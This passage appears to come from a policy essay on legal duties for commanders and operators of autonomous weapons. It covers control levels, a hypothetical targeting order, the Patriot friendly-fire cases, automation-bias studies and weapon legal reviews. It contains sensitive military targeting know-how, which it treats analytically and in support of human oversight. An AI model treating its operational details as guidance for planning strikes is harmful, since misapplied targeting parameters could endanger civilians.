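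The directive also requires designs that allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States said in 2016 that this phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on the setting.

Just Security gives an example of how loose wording can cause problems. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that its reconnaissance aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. The wording leaves unclear whether the swarm may now search for individual tanks that supposedly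 belonged to the formation. Capping the strikes at the number of tanks first seen would not settle the question, because the swarm could strike that many other vehicles instead. The order would need to require a new decision if the formation broke up.

Some current limits are largely procedural. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, as able to recognise and track targets by itself. But an operator still makes the final decision to engage, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. To the extent that this limit is procedural, a new order could remove it without any change to the drone. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the United States to make its reviews of autonomous weapons under the directive transparent and to limit waivers. Without that transparency, outsiders can hardly know what the department accepts as "appropriate".

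The directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Donald Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A White House memorandum with the same aim gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and Just Security described the update as still pending in late July. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December 2026, so the January 2023 version remains the latest public one.

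### How much control, and over what?

The American policy lets the department and its commanders decide the amount of control, but others have tried to specify it. Boulanin and colleagues sort control measures into controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on the environment, and control through human–machine interaction. The parameters include the target type, the search time and the fail-safe mechanisms.

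Controls on the environment change what the weapon may encounter. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and keep merchant ships out of it, and soldiers on land can put up barriers and warning signs. Users have to take these measures themselves, because they cannot be built into the weapon. Human–machine interaction covers supervising the weapon, vetoing its choices and switching it off.

Boulanin and colleagues argue that most missions need all three kinds of control, and that a weakness in one requires more of the others. If an enemy can put up convincing decoys, for instance, the commander might limit the weapon to a smaller area and keep an operator watching. They propose two tests for the combination. Users must be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the specific environment, and they must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in specific attacks. A crew that activated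 a highly predictable weapon out of habit could pass the first test and fail the second. Careful design cannot make up for a lack of control when the crew uses the weapon, because the designers did not know the circumstances of the attack.

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For all others, it recommends limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, including the number of strikes in one operation. People would have to supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. If a weapon's design made this impossible, it would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, with a back-up that deactivated it once it no longer served its military purpose.

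One of the ICRC's recommended limits is close to a firm rule, because states would allow these weapons only in situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A commander who found a farmhouse in the search area could not argue that the target's value justified the risk. But few places on land contain no civilian objects, so how restrictive the limit was would depend largely on whether "present" meant anywhere in the search area or only within reach of a likely strike.

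The non-profit Article 36 approaches the problem through "meaningful human control". Amoroso and Tamburrini's *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* credits it with putting this phrase at the centre of the debate from 2013. The phrase refers to control over individual attacks, so approving a weapon's design years before a strike would not give a government meaningful human control over that strike.

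Article 36's 2024 proposal turns the phrase into three duties. Users must sufficiently understand the weapon, including what will trigger it; sufficiently evaluate the place where they will use it; and limit its duration and area enough to apply the law meaningfully. The proposal would also prohibit weapons that target people directly and weapons that nobody could use in accordance with these duties. For example, a weapon would be unlawful if machine learning produced a target profile that users could not sufficiently understand, even though the treaty did not mention machine learning.

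Article 36 prefers duties of this kind to rules about hardware because an autonomous weapon system is often a process rather than a single object. An armed drone is part of such a system when a separate computer and sensors choose its targets, but not when an operator directs it against a specific target. A rule based on the drone's physical features would either miss the first use or restrict the second. However, all three duties depend on the word "sufficiently", and people will disagree about what is sufficient.

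Amoroso and Tamburrini try to reduce that disagreement by fixing the level of human control for different situations in advance. They think the purpose of human control is to prevent breaches of the law, keep somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives. Each of their "if–then" rules describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and then sets one of five levels of control.

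| Level | What the person does | When Amoroso and Tamburrini might allow it | What one human decision covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | By default | One attack |
| L2 | Chooses from targets that a program suggests | By default | One attack |
| L3 | Approves a target that a program has selected | Targets that people identified during planning, or targets of opportunity in a structured setting where a person confirms there are no civilians | One attack |
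| L4 | Supervises and can veto | Defence of sites or vehicles with people in them | Every attack until the person intervenes |
| L5 | Nothing after activation | Never | Not applicable |

Under this scheme, only L4 lets one human decision lead to repeated attacks. That would suit Phalanx, which Amoroso and Tamburrini name alongside the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS air-defence systems. Harpy could not keep working as it does now, because they treat loitering, like swarming and learned decision-making, as a strong reason for more human control. A person would probably have to approve each dive. A military that expected jamming would object that the munition might then be useless when it was most needed.

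The scheme also does not specify how many engagements one attack may contain. If a state counted six engagements as one attack, a single approval at L3 would cover all six. A treaty based on these levels would need to state that each approval covers one engagement.

In the "wider loop" approach, commanders exercise control while planning the mission. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who attribute this approach to the Netherlands, consider it too permissive, particularly for targets that nobody knew about beforehand and in areas where civilians live. Their criticism also applies to a duty to set limits before launch, but less strongly when the limits are tight. A plan that allows two strikes in thirty minutes over surveyed farmland leaves far less to the weapon than one that names only a target type.

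### An authorisation for a mission near a town

A hypothetical mission shows how a written order could apply these ideas. A commander wants to destroy mobile missile launchers hidden in farmland two kilometres from a town. The unit has four loitering munitions, each with one warhead. Two can strike after launch, and the other two will fly with their firing circuits locked.

| Line of the order | What the commander sets | What the weapon can enforce | What only people can do |
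|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Tracked missile launchers; radar signal and vehicle shape must both match | Ignores anything that does not match both | Check which civilian machines or decoys might match |
| Area | 12 square kilometres of farmland, with no strikes within 300 metres of its one farmhouse | Stays within the boundaries, if its navigation is accurate | Find out who lives and works there now |
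| Time | 06:10 to 06:40; no launch if the latest aerial footage is over 15 minutes old | Stops searching at 06:40 | Study the footage and judge whether it covers enough |
| Maximum engagements | Two, then a new decision | Keeps the other two munitions locked | Assess the first strikes before unlocking more |
| Munition | 2-kilogram warhead that explodes on contact | Cannot produce a larger explosion | Decide whether the expected harm is acceptable |
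| Stop conditions | Navigation fails; radio link is lost for 30 seconds; civilians come within 150 metres of a target; a strike hits the wrong object; residents start to evacuate | Aborts if navigation or the link fails | Recognise the other events and order a stop |

The weapon can enforce the maximum number of engagements almost completely, but only some of the stop conditions, because most of them require somebody to understand what is happening on the ground. Even where enforcement is reliable, the weapon only applies the limit it has received and cannot check whether, for example, a time limit of thirty minutes was a sensible choice.

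The commander needs some basis for that choice. Suppose footage from earlier mornings shows a farm vehicle entering the area about once every two hours, or 0.5 times an hour. If vehicles arrive at random and independently of one another, the chance that at least one enters during $T$ hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-0.5T}.$$

For a half-hour search this is about 22 per cent, and for a two-hour search about 63 per cent. The chance of hitting a vehicle is lower, because the vehicle would also have to match the profile or pass close to a strike. But the assumption that the area is empty weakens quickly as the search gets longer, so a careful commander would ask about the harvest, when more vehicles might be out.

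Suppose that the first two munitions hit launchers, but the footage shows a previously unnoticed tractor 200 metres from one of them. No stop condition has been met and the weapon has done what the order required, but the commander should not unlock the other two munitions on the original reasoning, because the survey missed a civilian. The commander might instead decide to send an aircraft to look again or to end the mission.

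The proposals would treat this order differently. It easily satisfies the American clause on time and area. The ICRC's recommended treaty could forbid the mission because there is a farmhouse in the search area, unless the commander redrew the boundary to exclude it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably want a person to approve each strike. Under the duties Article 36 proposes, whether the order was allowed would depend on how well the commander understood the profile and the area.

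### Judging the commander's choice

Suppose instead that the second munition strikes a tracked harvester because the enemy placed a decoy radar transmitter beside it. An investigator would have to decide whether the commander breached a duty when setting the limits.

The inquiry starts with what the commander knew, which is much easier to establish with a written record. It also covers what the commander could have found out. According to the ICRC, commanders must base their precautions on information from all reasonably available sources, and must do everything feasible to obtain what they need for a meaningful assessment. They must keep doing so until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. If a neighbouring unit had reported harvesters in those fields an hour earlier, the commander could not easily excuse the mistake by saying that nobody at headquarters had read the report.

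The next question is what the commander could have foreseen. The ICRC expects users to understand how the weapon's sensors work and how weather, darkness or enemy deception might affect them. If the enemy had used decoy transmitters all month and it was harvest time, the commander should have considered the combination, even if it had never happened before. If instead a bridge had collapsed after the launch and sent civilian traffic through the fields, the original limits might still have been reasonable, but an operator who saw the traffic would have had to stop the attack.

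The ICRC also counts indirect harm if it is reasonably foreseeable. A power line across the search area might supply a hospital, so an assessor would ask whether the commander had checked which objects, as well as which people, were near the likely targets.

The investigator then compares the order with the one a reasonable commander would have given with the same information and under the same time pressure. International judges made a similar comparison in the 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. They asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected.

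More than one limit will usually be reasonable. If searches of twenty, thirty and forty minutes were all defensible, an investigator should not find a breach merely because the commander chose forty and the investigator would have chosen twenty. An eight-hour search based on one look at the fields would be unreasonable. Orders for similar missions could help an investigator judge which limits are reasonable. If twenty such orders allowed between one and three strikes, a commander who allowed twelve would need a specific reason. This comparison is less useful if the whole force has become careless, because an unreasonable limit may then look normal.

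Two commanders who issued identical orders on identical information should receive the same assessment of the limits they set, even if one mission killed a farmer and the other harmed nobody. A civilian death is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for finding a breach. Because knowing the outcome can distort an investigator's judgement, the investigator could assess the order and its recorded reasons before learning what the weapon hit.

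### The case for duties on users, and the objection from vagueness

The mission near the town illustrates the main argument for user obligations. A commander can take into account the harvest, the farmhouse and the missed tractor, which no designer could have known about, and can decide that a mission is not worth the risk. A duty on users can also apply immediately to weapons already in service, whereas a design rule usually requires a state to modify or replace them.

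User obligations also help keep responsibility with people. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe how commanders, programmers, manufacturers and weapon reviewers could each cite their own limited role after an unlawful strike. Criminal responsibility normally requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and a prosecutor may be unable to prove any of these against any of them. A signed order with reasons makes the proof easier, because a commander who allowed twelve strikes after reading about harvesters plainly knew of the danger. If the only limit were a manufacturer's cap of twelve, the commander could say that the weapon had stayed within its approved settings.

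Such duties also fit existing law. IHL already requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, and a duty to set limits makes their obligations more specific.

Critics can answer that duties built on words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient" permit almost anything, because the people bound by them decide what the words require. A commander who allows forty engagements over a town can call that number appropriate in the circumstances, and the commander's government, which will hold most of the evidence, has little reason to disagree. The American directive gives this objection some force, because officials deliberately left its central term undefined.

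Configurable limits are the best way to make an obligation on users specific enough to assess. A treaty could require every autonomous weapon to remain inactive until a commander had entered an area, a period and a maximum number of engagements. The commander would then have to decide before the mission which figures were appropriate, and the weapon would enforce them. Afterwards, an investigator could ask why a named person had set the maximum at forty engagements, which is a much more precise question than whether the force had exercised enough judgement. Boulanin and colleagues regard the user's ability to restrict the parameters of use as the most basic requirement for the design of these weapons. A duty on users to set limits therefore also requires a duty on states to buy weapons that can enforce them.

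This reply only partly answers the objection, because a commander could enter the highest values every time, and the weapon would enforce nine hours and forty strikes as reliably as thirty minutes and two strikes. States could make this harder by leaving the fields blank instead of supplying default values, and by requiring a more senior officer to approve higher figures. For example, a captain might approve up to two engagements and a colonel up to six, with a higher fixed limit built into the weapon. If the whole chain of command wanted permissive limits, only the built-in limit would still restrict the weapon's use.

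Article 36 cautions against treating deactivation mechanisms as a solution in themselves, and the same applies to numbers on a control screen. Somebody who enters "two" may have copied it from the previous mission without looking at the map. Some duties also cannot be made into settings, such as an operator's duty to notice a family walking towards a target, or a commander's duty to believe the operator who reports it.

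## Can commanders and operators keep to such obligations in practice?

An operator who is meant to stop an attack when a family walks towards the target has to see the family, understand the danger and act before the weapon does. A commander who sets limits beforehand can act more slowly but has to anticipate more of what might happen. The fullest evidence on both comes from air defence, where soldiers have supervised highly automated weapons since the 1980s. Much of it concerns Patriot, an American system of radars and missile launchers used against aircraft and ballistic missiles.

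In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it, which makes it an autonomous weapon. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American units carried out 11 engagements with Patriot. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

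Late on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A nearby Patriot crew, watching for ballistic missiles, saw a symbol on their display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no answer. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

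The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and most were in place before the symbol appeared. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many models available worldwide instead of the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault its crew did not know about. The battery lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

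*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules of engagement. The crew had kept to their obligations as written, but this did not prevent the mistake.

Commanders then tried to add a human check, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s. Units left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic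 mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs on one point, stating that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. According to the summary, two batteries and the command centre each mistakenly reported a hostile missile, and each report made the others more confident. Agreement among three crews is good evidence only if their errors would be independent, which is doubtful when they use the same type of radar and software and talk to one another.

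The standby arrangement was a crude form of re-authorisation. Hawley says it failed because the person giving the order did not know, or forgot, what the weapon would do next. A re-authorisation order therefore needs to be impossible to mistake for a preparatory one.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and nine enemy missiles during the 30 days of the campaign, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each real target. Patriot's two wrong engagements amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties, but 18 per cent of its 11 engagements. Crews could not have learned from daily experience that nearly one in five engagements would be a mistake, because almost every day passed without one.

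### What supervision asks of people

The general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods, and that those who only monitor a machine are slower to notice trouble and to take over. He came to think that it was, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably.

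The crews' training made this worse. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised "rote drills" and judged Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Operational tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses.

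Users cannot foresee a fault that nobody has told them about. *Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) recounts an earlier Patriot failure, at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1991, when a battery missed an Iraqi Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Because of a timing error in the software, tracking became less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long. A commander with a duty to limit the weapon's running time would have had no reason to think that running it longer increased this risk.

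Even when people learn of a mistake at once, they may not stop the firing. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A Phalanx gun can empty its magazine in far less time. Janes reported that the Navy's investigators blamed a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the strike group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that too few people on board challenged what was happening.

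### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied it in 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from an aircraft's wing and tail shape whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation attributed to an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

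People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little familiarity with AI therefore seems to increase reliance on its advice, which matters for armies that give operators a short introductory course. Participants who were better at the task also switched less often. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got none right. Half of the advice was correct, so switching was not necessarily an error.

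In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| Result | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 9.0% | 3.9% |
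| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, after adjusting for background | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to follow the machine when it was wrong. They also paid more attention to what they were told about its testing. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when told it had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6 per cent when told it had not, while the public switched at almost the same rate either way.

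Kahn and colleagues probably go too far in reading the last row of the table as evidence that both groups distrust good advice. The 45 per cent is a share of all rounds, and only about half of the advice was correct, so it amounts to roughly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. The count apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Excessive distrust does happen, however. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew, under extreme stress, rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot it down in 1988.

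It is hard to say how much of the cadets' advantage came from training. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the cadets took it three years later. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited to take the survey completed it. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

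A bigger difficulty is that the task was easier than supervising a weapon. Participants formed their own view before seeing the machine's, and they had to act to get an answer wrong. An autonomous weapon classifies the target first and fires if the operator does nothing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure failures to act. They also cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varies. Making a weapon more consistently accurate may therefore make its operator worse at catching its remaining errors.

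### How many weapons can one person supervise?

The most relevant experiment is fairly old. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel redirect simulated missiles in flight to new targets. Each person managed 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Their performance and grasp of the situation fell markedly at 16. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops sharply once operators are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

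That threshold allows a rough calculation. Suppose each loitering munition asks for re-authorisation once every ten minutes on average, and a proper look at the images takes 30 seconds. With $n$ munitions, the operator is busy for a share of the time equal to

$$\frac{0.5\,n}{10} = 0.05\,n.$$

Twelve munitions would keep the operator busy 60 per cent of the time, and sixteen would do so 80 per cent of the time, which is over the threshold. These averages don't show how often requests overlap. With twelve munitions acting independently, the chance that at least one other will send a request during any given 30-second review is $1 - e^{-0.55}$, or about 42 per cent. In a real attack the requests would bunch more, because the munitions would reach the same enemy column at about the same time. When requests overlap, the operator must rush the reviews or let targets escape.

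Operators have fewer tasks if the weapon proceeds unless they object, but this does not remove the problem. Cummings and Mitchell modelled operators of several drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). When they included delays while an operator works out what is going on, the number of drones one person could manage fell by 36 per cent even in this mode, and by up to 67 per cent in others.

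None of these figures could serve as a legal maximum, because supervising sixteen missiles flying towards fixed points on an empty sea is easier than supervising two drones searching a town. But the figures do suggest that a duty to supervise should come with a limit on weapons per operator, which commanders can set and an inspector can check.

Armies are adopting software that can help fewer people find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which analyses images and other data, used twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand in the 2003 Iraq war. Maven recommends targets but does not fire on them. But if a hundredth of the staff handle the same number of targets, each person has far less time to question each one, unless the software has removed work that never involved judgement.

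### Limits under wartime pressure

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that crews should not use automatic mode, because the software dealt poorly with ambiguous targets. In 1991 crews switched it on, with good reason, against Iraqi Scuds, which arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley recounts that apparent success then made the Army complacent. It kept relying on automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience, despite his 1992 paper warning of the dangers. By 2003 the limit, which had rested on guidance alone, had largely gone, although the switch had not changed.

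After the F/A-18 was lost, the US Air Force withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. The restriction lasted for the rest of the campaign, and Hawley described similar ones as still in force in 2017. It probably held because a separate organisation controlled it, one whose own pilots were at risk. It also risked letting ballistic missiles through, because there is often no time to ask permission to fire at them, but Iraq happened to fire no more that Patriot needed to stop.

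Civilians under attack have no such organisation in the chain of command. The best-documented recent case is Israel's campaign in Gaza, where the army used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets. People approved the strikes and separate weapons carried them out, so the case is evidence about human review rather than autonomous weapons.

Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), published in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, quoted six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Some said that reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person the Lavender system had marked, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. They also said that the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians. The army denied that it used AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database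 for cross-checking intelligence, and said that analysts examined each target independently and that commanders assessed proportionality for each strike.

Kahn and colleagues think the reports of reviews lasting seconds are probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute the system's use to the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. If they are right, automation bias explains less of what happened, but the case is more worrying for anyone relying on limits set by users, because the commanders chose permissive limits.

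There is stronger evidence that commanders relaxed their limits. The New York Times, in *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), described an order issued within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes endangering up to 20 civilians each. In earlier conflicts, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit had rarely reached ten. Another order, on 8 October, set a combined limit of 500 civilians a day whom strikes could endanger. The high command removed that limit two days later. It tightened some rules from November, though they remained looser than before the war. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said that its forces had consistently followed the law.

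The daily cap is the closest thing to a per-operation limit that any armed force is known to have tried recently. It was a numerical cap that applied to the whole force, and it lasted two days. One case cannot show that every army would abandon such a cap, but it undermines the assumption that a numerical limit will last just because it is clear.

### Drones in Ukraine

The most common use of autonomy in Ukraine's attack drones requires much less of its users. A pilot finds a vehicle on a video feed and locks on to it, and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. Bondar, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

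Because the pilot chooses the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, and each decision leads to only one engagement. The pilot has also seen the target seconds before impact, so the situation has little time to change. But if the link fails, nobody can call the drone off, even if soldiers beside the vehicle then raise their hands.

Ukraine also uses small, fast interceptor drones against the long-range attack drones Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Ground radar and a pilot bring the interceptor close, and some models then home in by themselves. Here too, each interceptor strikes once, and its target carries no crew. The remaining dangers are falling debris and hitting friendly aircraft. The Patriot cases suggest that the danger to friendly aircraft will grow as both sides fly more drones.

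The Wall Street Journal reported in *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025) that some Ukrainian units had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. Soldiers mark a target zone, and the drones coordinate when each will strike. Three people run an operation that would otherwise need nine. With three drones, that is still one person per drone, but the appeal is the smaller crew, and an army short of soldiers has a strong reason to increase the number of drones per person.

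### Asking less of the operator

Defenders of user obligations can accept most of this evidence and reply that it counts only against live supervision, not against other duties on users. Armies can train people better, give them better displays and have them set limits before the mission, when they have hours to think instead of a minute.

Training helps to a degree. After 2003 the Army taught Patriot crews that the system could be wrong and how to query its classifications. But Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened the courses and still moved people on before they became proficient. Similar mistakes recurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script, which is when human intervention is most needed.

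Displays can also help, if operators have a say before the design is fixed. Ding quotes Hawley on an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money and fielded it anyway. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues suggests that the best designs make users check the machine's output themselves, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A re-authorisation screen could require the operator to identify the object in the image before showing the weapon's classification, as in the aircraft experiments.

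Limits set beforehand are the most promising. In the weeks before the invasion, somebody could have narrowed Patriot's criteria to the missiles Iraq was thought to have, loaded the missing codes and routed returning aircraft away from the batteries. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for this reason. Each measure would have reduced the danger without requiring the crew to be quicker or more sceptical. Limits set beforehand also suit mass missile attacks, where Hawley thinks automatic operation is justified.

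But planners had those weeks in 2003 and took none of these steps in time. Setting limits in advance gives the work to people with more time and information, but they still have to do it. It also offers little protection when the pressure for more strikes comes from above, as it did in Israel on the first day of the war.

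## How could compliance be checked and breaches punished?

Most of the evidence needed to check compliance with a technical constraint exists before anyone uses the weapon, in its design, test results and contract. There is little evidence to examine for a user obligation until a commander has given an order.

### Weapon reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the Protocol's more than 170 member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct such reviews. The United States and Israel conduct them without having joined the Protocol, though the United States regards its reviews as a matter of policy.

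States choose who conducts their legal reviews of new weapons. In the Netherlands, a working group chaired by the defence ministry's lawyers reports to a commission chaired by the Chief of Defence (Boddens Hosang, 2020, *Article 36 Reviews*). In other states, a single official may conduct the reviews. Most reviews are secret, but the Dutch released nearly all of theirs in 2020, some with passages blacked out, and have since published new ones whenever possible. According to the Lieber Institute's *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024), international law does not oblige any state to publish its reviews.

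Even a published review may reveal little about limits on engagements. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), by the Australian military lawyer Damian Copeland, explains that reviewers traditionally check whether a treaty bans the weapon and whether it is indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering by nature. They leave distinction, proportionality and precautions to users. Such a review could approve a loitering gun drone without considering how many engagements a commander might allow. Copeland proposes that reviewers also test the targeting software in realistic scenarios, varying the terrain, weather and tactics. Australia added this step to its official guide and planned to trial it over one to two years.

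Reviewers can also attach conditions to an approval. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but much worse at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it with a checklist for commanders, which the military would write into its rules of engagement, so that a weakness found in testing becomes an obligation on users.

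Configurable limits make reviews harder because reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. If the software accepts any engagement cap from 1 to 40 but the manufacturer expects military units to enter 2, a reviewer may examine only that setting and approve the weapon without assessing its use at 40. Reviewers could avoid this by assessing the highest value the weapon accepts or by requiring the manufacturer to block untested values.

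A weapon that changes after its legal review may need another. Buchan thinks it does only if the change is material, while Australia's guide envisages reviews throughout a weapon's service. On Buchan's test, entering 3 instead of 2 would not matter, but raising the ceiling from 8 to 40 probably would. Updates to recognition software are harder to classify. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy covers its tanks with tyres, the weapons stop recognising them, and engineers have to retrain the software within hours. The retrained software might also mistake a lorry carrying tyres for a tank. Under US Army rules, soldiers invalidate a weapon's original legal opinion if they substantially change the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects, but it is unclear whether retraining counts.

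In that article, two American military lawyers suggest letting legal advisers in the field carry out the first review. This would be faster, but the advisers would be working beside the commander who wanted the update, and probably without the technical experts Buchan considers necessary for complex systems.

Reviews would matter even more under a new treaty, since national reviewers would decide whether each weapon met the treaty's terms. The GGE on LAWS draft lists reviews among the measures that states should take "in addition to their legal obligations". Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that reviews are already a legal obligation for many states.

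### Tests and contracts

Engineers can test an engagement counter on a bench, with the firing circuit connected to a meter instead of a warhead. If the weapon has a probability $p$ of exceeding its cap in each trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Since $0.999^{3000}$ is about 0.05, engineers who run 3,000 trials without a failure can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A machine can run that many trials in a few days.

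Proving the same rate for mistakes about civilian vehicles takes far more work, because the rate may differ in each setting. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and decoys present or absent make 24 combinations, which would require 72,000 trials. An update to the recognition software could make all the results out of date. Engineers would run most of the trials in simulation, and somebody would then have to check the simulation against real vehicles.

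A user obligation allows much less testing in advance. Inspectors can confirm that orders, forms and training courses exist, and can watch crews in exercises, but crews who know they are being watched may behave better than they would in war.

Governments can demand both the limit and the proof of it when they buy the weapon. Goussac and Boulanin (2026), in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that militaries should turn their principles into requirements that are explicit, testable and fit for a contract before inviting bids, because adding safeguards later is difficult. Applied to repeated engagements, a clause might read:

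> The weapon shall not activate until a commander has entered an area, a period and a maximum number of engagements. It shall not accept a maximum above eight, and it shall send no firing signal once it has reached the number entered. The supplier shall provide its test data and a record of every later change to the software.

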